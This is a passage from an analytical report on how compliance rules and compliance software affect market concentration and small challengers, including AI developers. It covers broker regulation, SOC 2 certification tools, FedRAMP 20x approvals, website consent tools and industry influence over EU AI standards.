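This is good evidence that the rule made the carrying business more concentrated. The estimate may be too low, because carrying brokers in the comparison counties were also under the rule, which could have raised concentration there as well. More importantly, most customers probably don't know whether their broker is a carrying one. If they choose freely between the two kinds, their market includes all the non-carrying brokers, where the average HHI was only about 1,200, and they may hardly have noticed the change.

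### What cheaper software would have done

The rule imposed a new duty and pushed brokers to buy technology at the same time, so the study measures the effect of the rule, including the technology bought because of it. It doesn't show that compliance technology by itself concentrates markets. ERP software had been on sale for years before 2014, and the study doesn't examine a fall in its price.

The technology may even have made the new duty less burdensome for small brokers. Without it, a small broker might have had to hire several people to keep the same records by hand, or stop holding customers' assets. The study has no group of carrying brokers that faced the duty without access to the software, so this possibility is untested.

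Masli and co-authors compared companies with and without such software under Sarbanes-Oxley, but those companies had chosen whether to buy it. An ideal study would randomly assign a cheap tool to half of a group of brokers already under the 2014 rule, then compare how many in each half were still in business five years later.

ERP software is also a poor stand-in for the tools AI developers are likely to use. Installing it typically takes about a year, and Charoenwong and colleagues cite a McKinsey estimate that three-quarters of such projects run late or over budget. The cost comes early and isn't much lower for a small firm. The same is true of the in-house tool, which recovers its cost only for a developer with many releases.

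Suppose instead that the brokers in the example could subscribe to the basic system for $40,000 a year. The small broker would pay $90,000 for the system and the complaint tool and save $100,000, so it would buy both even if no rule required them. The rule would then cost neither broker anything, down from $950,000 a year for the small one and $50,000 for the large one. In this case, cheaper software would remove the advantage that the rule gave large firms.

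A subscription doesn't remove all the installation work, however. After the rule, carrying brokers had to merge separate sources of data into one. An AI agent can write a compliance report in minutes, but if a broker keeps its customers' holdings in five systems with conflicting records, somebody has to find out which one is right. AI may help with that, but reconciling the records is slower and riskier than drafting a document.

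### Compliance as a share of wages

Small brokers had the largest increase in costs, yet across the US economy it is medium-sized firms that devote the largest share of their wages to compliance. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, worked this out from data on what people do in their jobs:

1. A US government database describes occupations through 19,636 short statements of tasks. The researchers searched these for words such as "regulation", checked the matches by hand, and kept 829 tasks.
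2. They estimated how much of each occupation's work consists of those tasks. For compliance officers it is about 34 per cent, since they also do other things.
3. A government survey covering about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014 gave the number of people in each occupation and their pay. From this they calculated the share of each firm's wages that goes on compliance.

For example, a firm might pay one compliance officer $100,000 and 19 engineers $150,000 each, with the engineers spending 1 per cent of their time on regulation. Compliance then accounts for $34,000 of the officer's pay and $28,500 of the engineers', or about 2.1 per cent of all wages.

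The average firm spent 1.34 per cent of its wages on compliance, or 3.33 per cent on a broader definition that includes taxes. The share was highest at firms with about 500 employees, where it was 47 per cent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than at the largest. The largest firms therefore spent a share about a quarter higher than the smallest did, whereas a fixed cost that was the same for every firm would take up a larger share of wages at smaller firms.

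The same pattern appears within individual firms as their size changes, so it isn't just because medium-sized firms tend to be in heavily regulated industries. The pattern is clear in finance and retail but weaker in manufacturing and utilities. In 14 million job advertisements, medium-sized firms also asked for more compliance skills than small or large firms did for the same occupation.

A low share of wages doesn't always mean a light burden, because the measure leaves out work that firms pay outside lawyers and accountants to do. Such work made up only 3 to 9 per cent of compliance costs in industry surveys, but the share is probably higher for a firm with five employees. The measure also leaves out products that a firm never launched because of a rule, and it doesn't separately count the cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, which matters most to a new firm.

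Software is another gap. In an earlier version of the research, Trebbi and Zhang (2023) noted that their measure excluded spending on RegTech. A firm that replaced ten compliance clerks with a program would seem to have cut its compliance costs, even if the program cost as much as the clerks. The later version adds an estimate for equipment and finds a similar pattern, but the estimate is based on the tools each occupation typically uses, so it doesn't show whether one firm has better compliance software than another of the same size.

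### Why medium-sized firms spend most

Trebbi and colleagues tested three explanations. One is that small firms are exempt from many rules and become subject to them as they grow. Another is that compliance has fixed costs, which large firms can spread over more employees. The third is that regulators inspect small firms less, so small firms don't bother to comply.

To separate the effect of rules from that of enforcement, the researchers looked at what happened when federal agencies added requirements and when they hired more staff to enforce existing ones. Some compliance tasks grew mainly after new requirements, and others mainly after new hiring. Tasks linked to requirements accounted for 97 per cent of the gap in compliance spending, as a share of wages, between the smallest firms and those with about 500 employees. Spending on tasks linked to enforcement was about the same share of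 wages at firms of every size.

The 97 per cent figure is approximate because the researchers couldn't tell the two causes apart for 35 per cent of the tasks, so they assigned half of each of those tasks to requirements and half to enforcement. Still, exemptions seem to explain much more of the rise than a lack of inspections does.

The decline above 500 employees is consistent with fixed costs. Specialists' share of compliance work is almost three times as large at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50, and specialists presumably do the work faster. A firm with 500 employees may be subject to most of the same rules as a much larger firm but not have enough work to keep a specialist busy on each rule.

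This research compares the cost of existing rules across firms of different sizes, so it doesn't measure the effect of a new rule or a compliance tool. But it suggests that a tool could help medium-sized firms most. They could rent a compliance agent by the month to do some of the work of a specialist they can't afford to employ full-time. They would still become subject to more rules as they grew, but each rule would cost less to follow.

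### Challengers that grow into the rules

Exemptions make it easier for small firms to enter a market but leave "a big hill to climb" when those firms expand (Fortune, 2024). Brokers didn't face this problem because the 2014 rule applied based on what a broker did, regardless of its size. Even carrying brokers with only a handful of employees faced the full cost at once.

The American state AI laws have a revenue threshold, so a challenger is like a small firm that will face more rules as it grows. The EU's AI Act has no such threshold, so a small developer that trains one large model is covered whatever its revenue, more like a small carrying broker.

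Unlike a small broker, a challenger in AI probably has modern systems. Among carrying brokers with below-median technology, profits fell by 29 per cent of earlier capital, compared with 13 per cent among those with better technology. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, part of the apparent disadvantage of being small came from having old systems. A company that trains AI models already keeps detailed digital records, and its engineers could connect them to a compliance tool more easily than a broker could replace software from the 1990s.

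The extra compliance cost that the wage data show for mid-sized firms would also be small for a challenger. A challenger with 500 employees and a wage bill of $200 million would spend about $3.3 million a year on compliance work at the 1.67 per cent rate that Trebbi and colleagues found for firms of that size. At the largest firms' rate it would spend $2.8 million, so software that closed the whole gap would save it $0.5 million a year. That would hardly matter to a company spending $1 billion a year, mostly on computing. It would matter more to a downstream developer that spends most of its money on staff. The figures predate today's AI laws, though, and the outside safety reviews that a frontier developer pays for wouldn't show up in its wages.

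If the burden does become too heavy, a challenger can stop training its own models and build products on a competitor's. Carrying brokers have a similar option, since they can avoid the stricter rule by paying another broker to hold their customers' assets. Few do this, because they would have to move their records to the other broker and share their fees with it. A challenger that stopped training models would keep its customers and might become more profitable. It would still count as a surviving AI company, but one fewer company would be trying to reach the frontier.

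## Certification software, federal cloud approval and consent tools in use

Small brokers that subscribe to a compliance system share the cost of developing it. Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, proposed the same arrangement for AI start-ups, calling it "compliance as a service". A specialist company would learn the rules of many countries, turn them into technical plans, and spread the expense over its customers.

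Wu and Liu run PerceptIn, a start-up that makes small self-driving vehicles. It spent an average of $344,000 per project on compliance, compared with about $150,000 on research and development. In a European city, it allowed 20 working days for the regulatory process but needed 400, because each answer led to new questions. In China, it spent $25,000 a month on a site for testing and demonstrations. In Japan, it spent two years and $500,000 on promotion and preparation to win the government's confidence.

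A shared service could have helped most in Europe, where a specialist might already have answered similar questions for another customer. It would still have needed a test site in China, and its good reputation would not easily have transferred to PerceptIn in Japan. These figures come from one company, and their authors have an interest in lighter compliance burdens. However, markets for shared compliance tools do now exist.

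### Security certificates

A software start-up that wants to sell to a bank often has to show it a SOC 2 report, though no general law requires one. An accounting firm writes the report, giving its opinion on how the start-up protects customers' data, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the start-up's controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

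Vanta and Drata sell software that prepares companies for this audit. It connects to a company's cloud accounts, staff records and laptops, and repeatedly checks, for example, whether former employees still have access. It stores the results for the auditor and warns the company when a check fails. YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile of a competitor, adds that companies can reuse evidence for other standards, including one for managing AI. Thoropass's customers report finishing audits up to 60 per cent faster, but the profile doesn't explain how this was measured.

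There seems to be no independent survey of what start-ups pay. Suppose the software costs $10,000 a year, the audit costs $15,000, and preparing by hand would take 300 hours at $100 an hour. If the software does all the preparation, the start-up's total cost falls from $45,000 to $25,000, most of which is the auditor's fee. The $20,000 saving matters to a downstream developer with five employees but would be negligible for a challenger that spends $1 billion a year.

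The market for certification software is fairly concentrated. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* estimates annualised revenue of about $220 million for Vanta when it raised money in 2025, $98 million for Drata that January and $9 million for Oneleet that September. Many smaller vendors also compete, so a start-up can choose between sellers.

SOC 2 existed before these products, so this market comes closer than most to showing the software's effect. But nobody seems to have measured whether more small companies won large customers once the software became common. Scytale, another vendor, advertised in New York in June 2026 that AI start-ups were losing deals because they had no SOC 2 report (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing*). That is a sales pitch, but if it's true, the report has become a condition of entry to the market. Cheap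 software may have encouraged this, since customers can more reasonably demand a report that every supplier can afford.

### When buyers doubt the certificate

In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that sold certification software, of fabricating evidence for security certificates and sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper testing. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported the accusation, and IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treated it as unproven. According to DevelopmentCorporate's blog post *The Delve Whistleblower Files*, Delve denied fabricating reports, and its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations misleading.

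Delve had promised to use AI agents to get companies certified in days instead of weeks or months, and told Inc. in January that it had more than 1,000 customers. An agent can collect documents that fast, but it can't shorten the months that a Type 2 report covers, so a buyer who sees a very quick certificate should ask which type it is.

Even an unproven accusation can hurt small firms that did nothing wrong. Suppose large customers start accepting reports only from well-known auditors, which charge $50,000. The start-up in the example would then pay $60,000, including the software, which is more than the $45,000 it would have paid for an ordinary auditor without the software. The $60,000 is 12 per cent of revenue for a company that brings in $500,000 and 0.1 per cent for one that brings in $60 million.

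Doubts about cheap certificates also help established software vendors. Sacra expects Vanta to gain as Delve's customers redo their certifications and buyers grow wary of fast, cheap automation. IANS warns that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may be legally liable for it, which gives them another reason to choose a well-known vendor.

RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), a press release from a firm with a commercial interest, compares the SOC 2 market to the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. The comparison raises the question of how independent an auditor has to be. Thoropass both sells the software and employs auditors, so its customers don't have to find an auditor themselves, but those auditors judge evidence collected by their own employer's product. Illinois will require auditors to be independent of the AI developer,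 but such a rule doesn't necessarily cover an auditor's ties to the developer's software vendor.

### Approval to sell cloud services to the US government

Private certificates may not help much with government approval. When the US government tested a faster way to approve cloud services in 2025, none of the participants wanted to reuse an existing assessment such as SOC 2, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*.

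The FedRAMP programme checks the security of cloud services for federal agencies. Under its traditional process, a company usually had to find an agency to sponsor it, describe its security in hundreds of pages, and hire an approved assessor. The agency then reviewed the documents, and FedRAMP reviewed them again.

For *Cloud Security* (2024), GAO asked 13 providers what federal cloud approval had cost them. Eight gave estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The estimates vary partly because providers counted different costs. One reported only its assessor's fee of about $367,000, while a small business reported $3 million for staff, contractors, the assessor and changes to its systems. Several providers had to make substantive system changes, replacing their encryption or building a separate version of their service for the government.

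Two of the three small businesses in the sample also had trouble finding a sponsor. Agencies wanted to use their products but didn't want to pay for the review. Compliance software doesn't solve this problem, because a company with perfect documents may still have no agency to send them to.

### Machine-readable evidence and FedRAMP 20x

OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is a set of file formats from the US standards agency NIST for security plans and test results. A security plan in OSCAL has labelled fields that software can read, where a traditional plan is a long document written for people. Greatly simplified, the information about one security control might look like this:

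```
control:      AC-2, account management
claim:        accounts close when staff leave
check:        compare accounts with staff list daily
last result:  pass, 2026-11-30
evidence:     accounts-1130.json
```

An agency's software can search thousands of such entries for failed or overdue checks. But if the staff list is out of date, the daily comparison will pass even though a former employee still has access.

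FedRAMP 20x, which the government announced in March 2025, changes the approval process as well as the file format. Companies don't need a sponsor, and they show that they meet a set of "Key Security Indicators", as far as possible through continuous automated checks. In June 2026, FedRAMP (2026) published new rules and its own file formats for these submissions. After the second trial, FedRAMP noted that reviews went faster when companies submitted consistent machine-readable files and clearly defined what would count as a failed check. Assessors still complained that they didn't know how deeply to test.

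Approvals rose sharply at about the same time:

| | Before the overhaul | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in a fiscal year | fewer than 60 (2024) | 144 (2025) |
| FedRAMP's final review | often over a year | about five weeks or less |
| Agency sponsor | usually necessary | not necessary under 20x |
| FedRAMP's budget | $22 million | $11 million |
| Small companies' share | about 10% (2023) | no published figure |

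In the 2025 fiscal year, 131 of the 144 federal cloud approvals came through the old process and only 13 through 20x, according to a review by FedRAMP (2025), so the software can't account for most of them. The old process sped up because managers moved nearly all the staff onto the backlog and because the final review changed. Reviewers now check that agencies have enough information to judge the risk, whereas before they tried to eliminate all risk.

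The programme did this with fewer people. According to MeriTalk, its director said it had lost more than 50 employees and was down to 28. Automation may have contributed, but the timing suggests that a more lenient final review accounts for most of the speedup. The five weeks also cover only that final review. GSA (2025), which runs FedRAMP, compares the five weeks with an earlier average of over a year, and neither figure includes the time a company spends preparing.

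By early November 2026, FedRAMP 20x had grown to seven certificates at the new entry level, "Class A", and more than two dozen from the trials at higher levels. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that nearly 100 more products had begun the process. Perplexity, an AI search company, was the first to earn the mid-level "Class C" under the full new rules. OpenAI had a Class C certificate from the trial, Google had one at a lower level, and Anthropic was going through the process.

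### A fast lane for popular AI services

Perplexity's success suggests that a company need not be among the largest to gain federal cloud approval. However, in August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began to prioritise AI assistants that met several conditions. One was either demand from at least five large federal agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers.

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. A challenger with an equally secure product and two interested agencies would not have qualified without the council's backing. FedRAMP gave prioritised companies extra help before they applied, set them no application deadline, and promoted their services to agencies afterwards.

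FedRAMP (2025) later announced that it also planned to assess the first three prioritised services itself. Providers normally hire an assessor for this, which can cost as much as $367,000, according to GAO's survey. The government had a sensible reason to help, since its employees wanted AI tools quickly and these companies offered large discounts. But as a result, companies with existing demand got more help with compliance than companies still trying to create demand.

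The second trial was also closed to most newcomers. FedRAMP accepted only companies that had passed the first trial, AI services that it had prioritised, and a few kinds of tool that the programme needed, such as compliance software. It received 14 submissions, compared with 26 in the first trial. Restricting entry was probably a practical way for a small staff to test a new process. The programme opened more widely in 2026, but a company that missed both trials still lost a year of experience and possible sales.

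### Whether small companies gained access

The share of small companies is hard to track. FedRAMP (2018) put it at over 30 per cent of providers. In 2023 the acting director put it at about 10 per cent of almost 300 certified companies (Route Fifty, *FedRAMP, StateRAMP cultivate small biz providers*, 2023).

These two figures may not measure the same thing. The 2018 count may include companies that were still applying, since FedRAMP had interviewed more than 40 small businesses at every stage of the process. That count used a federal definition of "small" that allowed up to $35.5 million in sales and roughly 1,500 employees. If the decline is real, it came before 20x, so the new programme didn't cause it.

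People close to the programme have asked for better data for years. ITIF's *Require FedRAMP to Track More Granular Metrics* (2020) recommended that Congress require the programme to track approval times by company size. A 2024 draft from FSCAC, the programme's advisory committee, proposed measuring small companies' costs and waiting times, then using automation and simpler documents to cut costs by 25 per cent and waiting times by 30 per cent. One member noted that the committee had little information on what the barriers were. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed that companies report their assessment costs, which would at least show whether 20x is cheaper.

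Evidence from federal spending is also inconclusive. GovWin IQ's *How are Small Businesses Faring in the Federal Cloud Market?* compares ten civilian agencies over three years and finds that cloud spending with small firms rose at five and fell at five. Small firms do best selling finished software, which costs less to provide than computing power, but the licences tend to be short-term, so an agency can easily cut its spending.

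Several changes other than software should help small firms. In July, FedRAMP (2026) explained that its new classes let a company start with a cheaper certificate and invest more as agencies show interest. That month, the Department of Veterans Affairs also clarified that a company can win a cloud contract before it has a certificate (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

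Whether a small company must get certified before bidding or only after winning a contract matters a good deal. Suppose certification costs $1 million and a company has a one-in-four chance of winning a contract that would bring in $2 million of gross profit. If it must get certified first, it would spend $1 million for an expected gross profit of $500,000, so it stays out. If it can wait until it wins, it can expect to make $1 million on each contract it wins, after paying for certification. Software that halved the cost of certification would only let the company break even if it still had to get certified before bidding.

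Assessors could still become a bottleneck, because a company that can produce compliance evidence cheaply still has to pay an assessor to check it. Coalfire's *RAMPcon Insights* claims that the company is connected to 50.7 per cent of all cases in which agencies or other providers reuse a certified service, more than its next two competitors combined. This figure overstates Coalfire's share of assessments if its clients' services are reused more often than others, but it suggests that a few firms carry out many of the assessments.

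### Consent tools on websites

European websites bought compliance tools on a much larger scale after the GDPR. A consent tool shows visitors a cookie banner, records their choices, and passes those choices to the companies that handle the site's advertising.

In *Measuring the Emergence of Consent Management on the Web*, Maximilian Hils, Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme (2020) used 161 million automated visits to web pages to estimate that adoption of consent management tools doubled between June 2018 and June 2019 and doubled again by June 2020. Use was most common on moderately popular sites, roughly those ranked between 50th and 10,000th in the world. The largest sites can build their own consent banners, and many small sites don't have one.

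OneTrust and Quantcast were the leading suppliers of consent tools. Quantcast, which makes its money from advertising, gave its tool away, so even a tiny website could afford it. A free tool removes almost all the administrative cost of asking for consent, but websites still lose advertising revenue when visitors refuse.

Most large consent tools can use a common format called the Transparency and Consent Framework, or TCF. It works like this:

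1. IAB Europe, the online advertising industry's association, defines the purposes for which companies may ask to use data, such as measuring an advertisement's audience. It also keeps a list of registered vendors.
2. The consent tool shows a visitor the purposes and vendors, and records the answers.
3. The tool turns the answers into a short code, the TC String, and sends it to the vendors.
4. Each vendor is supposed to read the code and use the visitor's data only as it allows.

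Consent software could help small advertising vendors, because any vendor can register and appear in the same banner as Google. But websites still choose which registered vendors to use. Johnson and colleagues found that in the week after the GDPR took effect, vendor concentration rose as much on sites with consent software as on sites without it.

The format doesn't guarantee compliance either. In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2020), Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos ran detailed tests on 560 websites that used the framework and found at least one suspected violation on 54 per cent of them. Some sites recorded consent before the visitor had chosen, and a few recorded it after the visitor had refused. Vendors receiving the code could not tell whether the visitor had actually consented.

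In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority found that IAB Europe's consent framework broke the GDPR and fined IAB Europe €250,000. IAB Europe appealed, arguing that it only published a standard and wasn't responsible for the data. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the TC String can be personal data and that IAB Europe can share responsibility for it. In May 2025 a Brussels court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds but kept the fine. It held IAB Europe jointly responsible for creating and using the TC Strings, though not for everything advertisers do with the data afterwards.

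A shared tool can therefore give thousands of companies the same legal problem at once. A large publisher can pay its lawyers to work out what to change. A small one has to wait for its supplier, but it benefits when the supplier fixes the problem for everyone. An AI developer that relies on a popular compliance product would be in the same position if a court rejected the interpretation of the law built into the product.

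A powerful customer can also gain control over such a tool. Since January 2024, Google has required websites that use its advertising products in Europe to use a Google-certified consent tool that supports the TCF. Google has certified dozens of tools, so websites still have plenty of choice. But a company that wants to sell a new one now needs approval from Google, which offers its own consent tool.

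### Competitors as suppliers

AI developers could come to depend on their competitors in a similar way. Vendors now sell AI agents for compliance work. Vanta's agent-based product, for instance, earned its own Class C certificate in July 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Vanta's Cloud Offering Achieves FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*). There seems to be no public count of how many such products run on frontier developers' models.

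Frontier models are good enough for compliance work. In Virgolin and colleagues' contest on the EU's AI Act, GPT-5.5 with a basic search tool matched the best specialised products on legal accuracy. A compliance vendor can therefore rent OpenAI's model, but OpenAI could also sell directly to the vendor's customers.

A frontier developer probably couldn't raise a challenger's costs much by overcharging compliance software vendors for the model they rent. Suppose a vendor charges $15,000 a year and spends $500 of that renting a model. If the model's price tripled, the vendor would need another $1,000, about 7 per cent of what it charges. The developer also has competitors, so the vendor could switch to another developer's model or run one whose weights are free to download.

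The information the agent reads is more sensitive. To check a challenger's compliance, it may need access to security weaknesses, safety test results and plans for future releases. If the agent runs on a competitor's servers, the challenger has to rely on a contract that forbids the competitor from viewing the data or training on it. A cautious challenger might run the agent on its own computers with a somewhat weaker model, or keep doing the most sensitive work by hand. Either choice gives up some of the saving, while the competitor can use its best model on its own data without exposing that data to a rival.

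Federal approval can narrow the choice of suppliers. Under the traditional rules, a certified service generally had to buy from other certified services, and an FSCAC member complained that this created "a small circle of premium offerings". The committee's draft also proposed that small companies build on the approved security of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They would have less to document and assess themselves, but would be tied more closely to companies that sell AI models and computing power. FedRAMP has since made it easier to use uncertified suppliers for some purposes. Since November 2026 its marketplace has listed each service's outside suppliers and marked which are certified, so a researcher could count how many approved products depend on a frontier developer.

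## Who writes AI standards and rules: the record on capture

A challenger can usually buy compliance software from a supplier that isn't a competitor, but it can't choose which rules to follow, and large AI companies also help to write those. If these companies can shape the rules in their own favour, cheap compliance software may do little for their competitors.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

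The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have linked it with the idea ever since.

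Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to keep out new firms. He used American limits on oil imports to explain why an industry might prefer this to a subsidy. The limits cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refiner. He also noted that the US airline regulator hadn't allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

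More encouragingly for challengers, he also found that regulators tend to treat small firms generously because these firms have more weight in politics than in the market. For example, the smallest oil refiners were allowed to import 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. The $500 million revenue threshold in the state AI laws fits this pattern.

Stigler thought that researchers could work out a law's real purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They define capture as regulation that is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, by the industry's own intent and action. To show it, a researcher needs three things:

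1. an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Suppose a new audit rule drives a small AI developer out of business and its largest competitor picks up the customers. That counts as evidence of capture under Stigler's method. The stricter test also requires that the competitor pushed for the rule and that the rule serves the public worse than the policy it replaced.

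The first requirement is the hardest, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter has suggested inferring the public interest from the purpose of laws that have passed. This works well for standards and codes written under an existing law, such as the EU's AI Act, but helps much less with lobbying over a bill, when lawmakers are still deciding what the purpose should be.

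Carpenter and Moss also distinguish capture that keeps out competitors from "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that bind it. Both harm the public, but only the first necessarily makes it harder for new companies to compete. A weak safety law, for example, may harm the public while adding little to a new company's costs.

They admit that their test may miss some real cases because intent is hard to prove. They think the old airline regulator comes closest to passing it, but they question the evidence even in that case.

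### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The AI Act requires the providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level, but it doesn't say what level that is. European standards bodies are supposed to supply such details in harmonised standards. The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the EU's ombudsman:

1. The Commission asks the standards bodies for a standard on a given part of the law.
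2. A committee of experts drafts it, with Commission officials present as observers.
3. The Commission checks the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. From then on, a company that follows the standard automatically counts as obeying that part of the law. This is called a presumption of conformity.

A company may comply without following the standard, but then it has to make its own case to the regulator. Most companies will therefore follow the standard, and compliance software will probably check against it. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards includes clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce, both of which suit software.

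Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up the committee for AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The Commission has asked it for standards on high-risk systems, so its work matters more to downstream developers than to frontier developers.

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to take part:

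| Who they work for | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group added the first two rows together and reported that companies and consultancies made up 55 per cent. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, and nearly a quarter from American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list. The companies the report names are mostly established technology firms and don't include OpenAI or Anthropic.

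In January 2025 the Commission told the campaigners that industry still made up the majority, which it considered natural for such technical work. But a year later it cited a March 2025 questionnaire, run by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half.

These counts may conflict less than they seem to. If the 24 consultants described themselves as independent, the campaigners' list would be 62 per cent non-corporate. Consultants don't have to say publicly who pays them, so outsiders can't tell which label is fairer. They also can't check the questionnaire, because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

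Both counts are also incomplete. The Commission has put the number of experts at more than 200. If it were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39 to 68 per cent, depending on who the 57 people missing from the campaigners' list work for. The campaigners saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but company employees may well use LinkedIn more than trade unionists do.

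Attendance is a poor guide to influence. An official active in one national committee told the campaigners that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the text. A multinational can also join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One expert described people from seven countries who made very similar points and turned out to have the same manager.

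A small AI company can rarely afford to take part in writing standards. The European Trade Union Confederation's representative called following the work a full-time job. If that costs €150,000 a year, it is 15 per cent of revenue for a company that brings in €1 million. AI agents can reduce only part of this cost, unlike the cost of paperwork. They can read drafts and suggest comments, but a company still needs someone at the meetings whom the other experts trust.

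The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, accepted that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit participants. In response to public interest, he had also published an overview of the committee's unfinished work, a step he called highly unusual for a standards committee. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) adds that anyone in a member country can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, even without joining a standards body. Commenting costs much less than attending meetings, but it happens after the experts have settled the structure of the text.

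Small firms do hold one important position through Small Business Standards, an EU-funded organisation that represents them. It leads the working group on standards for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are some of the main standards for the AI Act. A group's leader has considerable say over when the group has reached consensus.

### An attempt that failed

The best-documented case of company influence concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI work. An expert who sat on both the international and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard to use it for the AI Act's quality management rules. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also editing the European one.

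For the first part of the test, the public interest is the AI Act's aim of protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The international standard treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation. The expert said the international committees' definition of risk would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. Companies that already followed the standard would have had little to change.

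If the expert is right, the industry acted, and adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have moved policy away from the law's purpose. But other experts objected and the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, so the shift didn't happen. This looks like an attempt at corrosive capture that European officials stopped.

The dispute still delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay, though slow progress is normal. CEN-CENELEC's *Updated CEN CENELEC follow up to IMCO structured dialogue with EVP Séjourné* cites an average of 6.1 years from the Commission's request for a harmonised standard to the standard's publication in the Official Journal. When the Commission replied to the ombudsman, no standard for the AI Act had been published there.

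Delay in setting standards probably hurts small companies more than large ones, whoever causes it. Without a standard, each company has to decide what "acceptable" means and defend its answer. Vendors of compliance software also have to guess, and may have to rewrite their products when the standard arrives.

The finished text also used to be hard to get, because standards bodies usually sell their standards. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose them once they have legal effect, but not while they are drafts. A small vendor should therefore be able to read the rules it has to program, though a company on the committee will have seen drafts years earlier.

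Campaigners treated the committee's make-up as a problem in itself in *Bias baked in*, and later complained to the ombudsman. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration. She found that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but stressed the need for transparency. Her inquiry examined how the Commission supervises the process, so it doesn't settle how much influence any company had.

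Karen Yeung and her co-author, Shaw, want to take politically disputed standards away from the private bodies and have the Commission preside over "common specifications" instead, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The AI Act allows this, but the Commission told the ombudsman that it had no such plans for now.

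The result may matter outside Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that companies would sell some EU-compliant products worldwide instead of building two versions. A requirement that suits large companies in Europe could then become the norm for small companies elsewhere.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

For frontier developers, the EU's voluntary code of practice matters more than the standards. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in helping draft it, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

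Model developers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants couldn't attend. During the drafting, Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that developers would do most of the work in these workshops. The Commission had a reasonable case for these meetings, since only developers know how they train and test their models. But private meetings give companies a chance to weaken a text without anyone else hearing their arguments.

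Opportunity alone doesn't meet the stricter test. A researcher would also need to know what the developers asked for in the workshops, and whether later drafts moved towards their requests and away from the law's purpose. Meta's refusal to sign the final code suggests that not all the large companies got what they wanted. OpenAI was more satisfied, and its *Public policy agenda* describes OpenAI as the first American company to sign.

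The workshops probably separated developers of general-purpose models from everyone else more than they separated large companies from small ones. Challengers such as Mistral were among the model developers. Downstream developers had only a supporting role, although they rely on what model developers are required to disclose.

### Defaults built into tools

Even a rule that nobody has captured needs interpretation before software can check it. Suppose a law requires extra security for any model that can "reliably" break into computer systems. A programmer has to turn that word into numbers, and a testing tool might come with these settings:

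```
tasks:               500 practice break-ins
attempts per task:   1
flag the model if:   it solves more than 20% of tasks
```

A model with an 8 per cent chance of solving each task passes when it gets one attempt per task. With ten independent attempts per task, the same model would solve about 57 per cent of them, and the tool would flag it. Whoever chose the default number of attempts has effectively decided, without any change in the law, whether the developer has to pay for the extra security.

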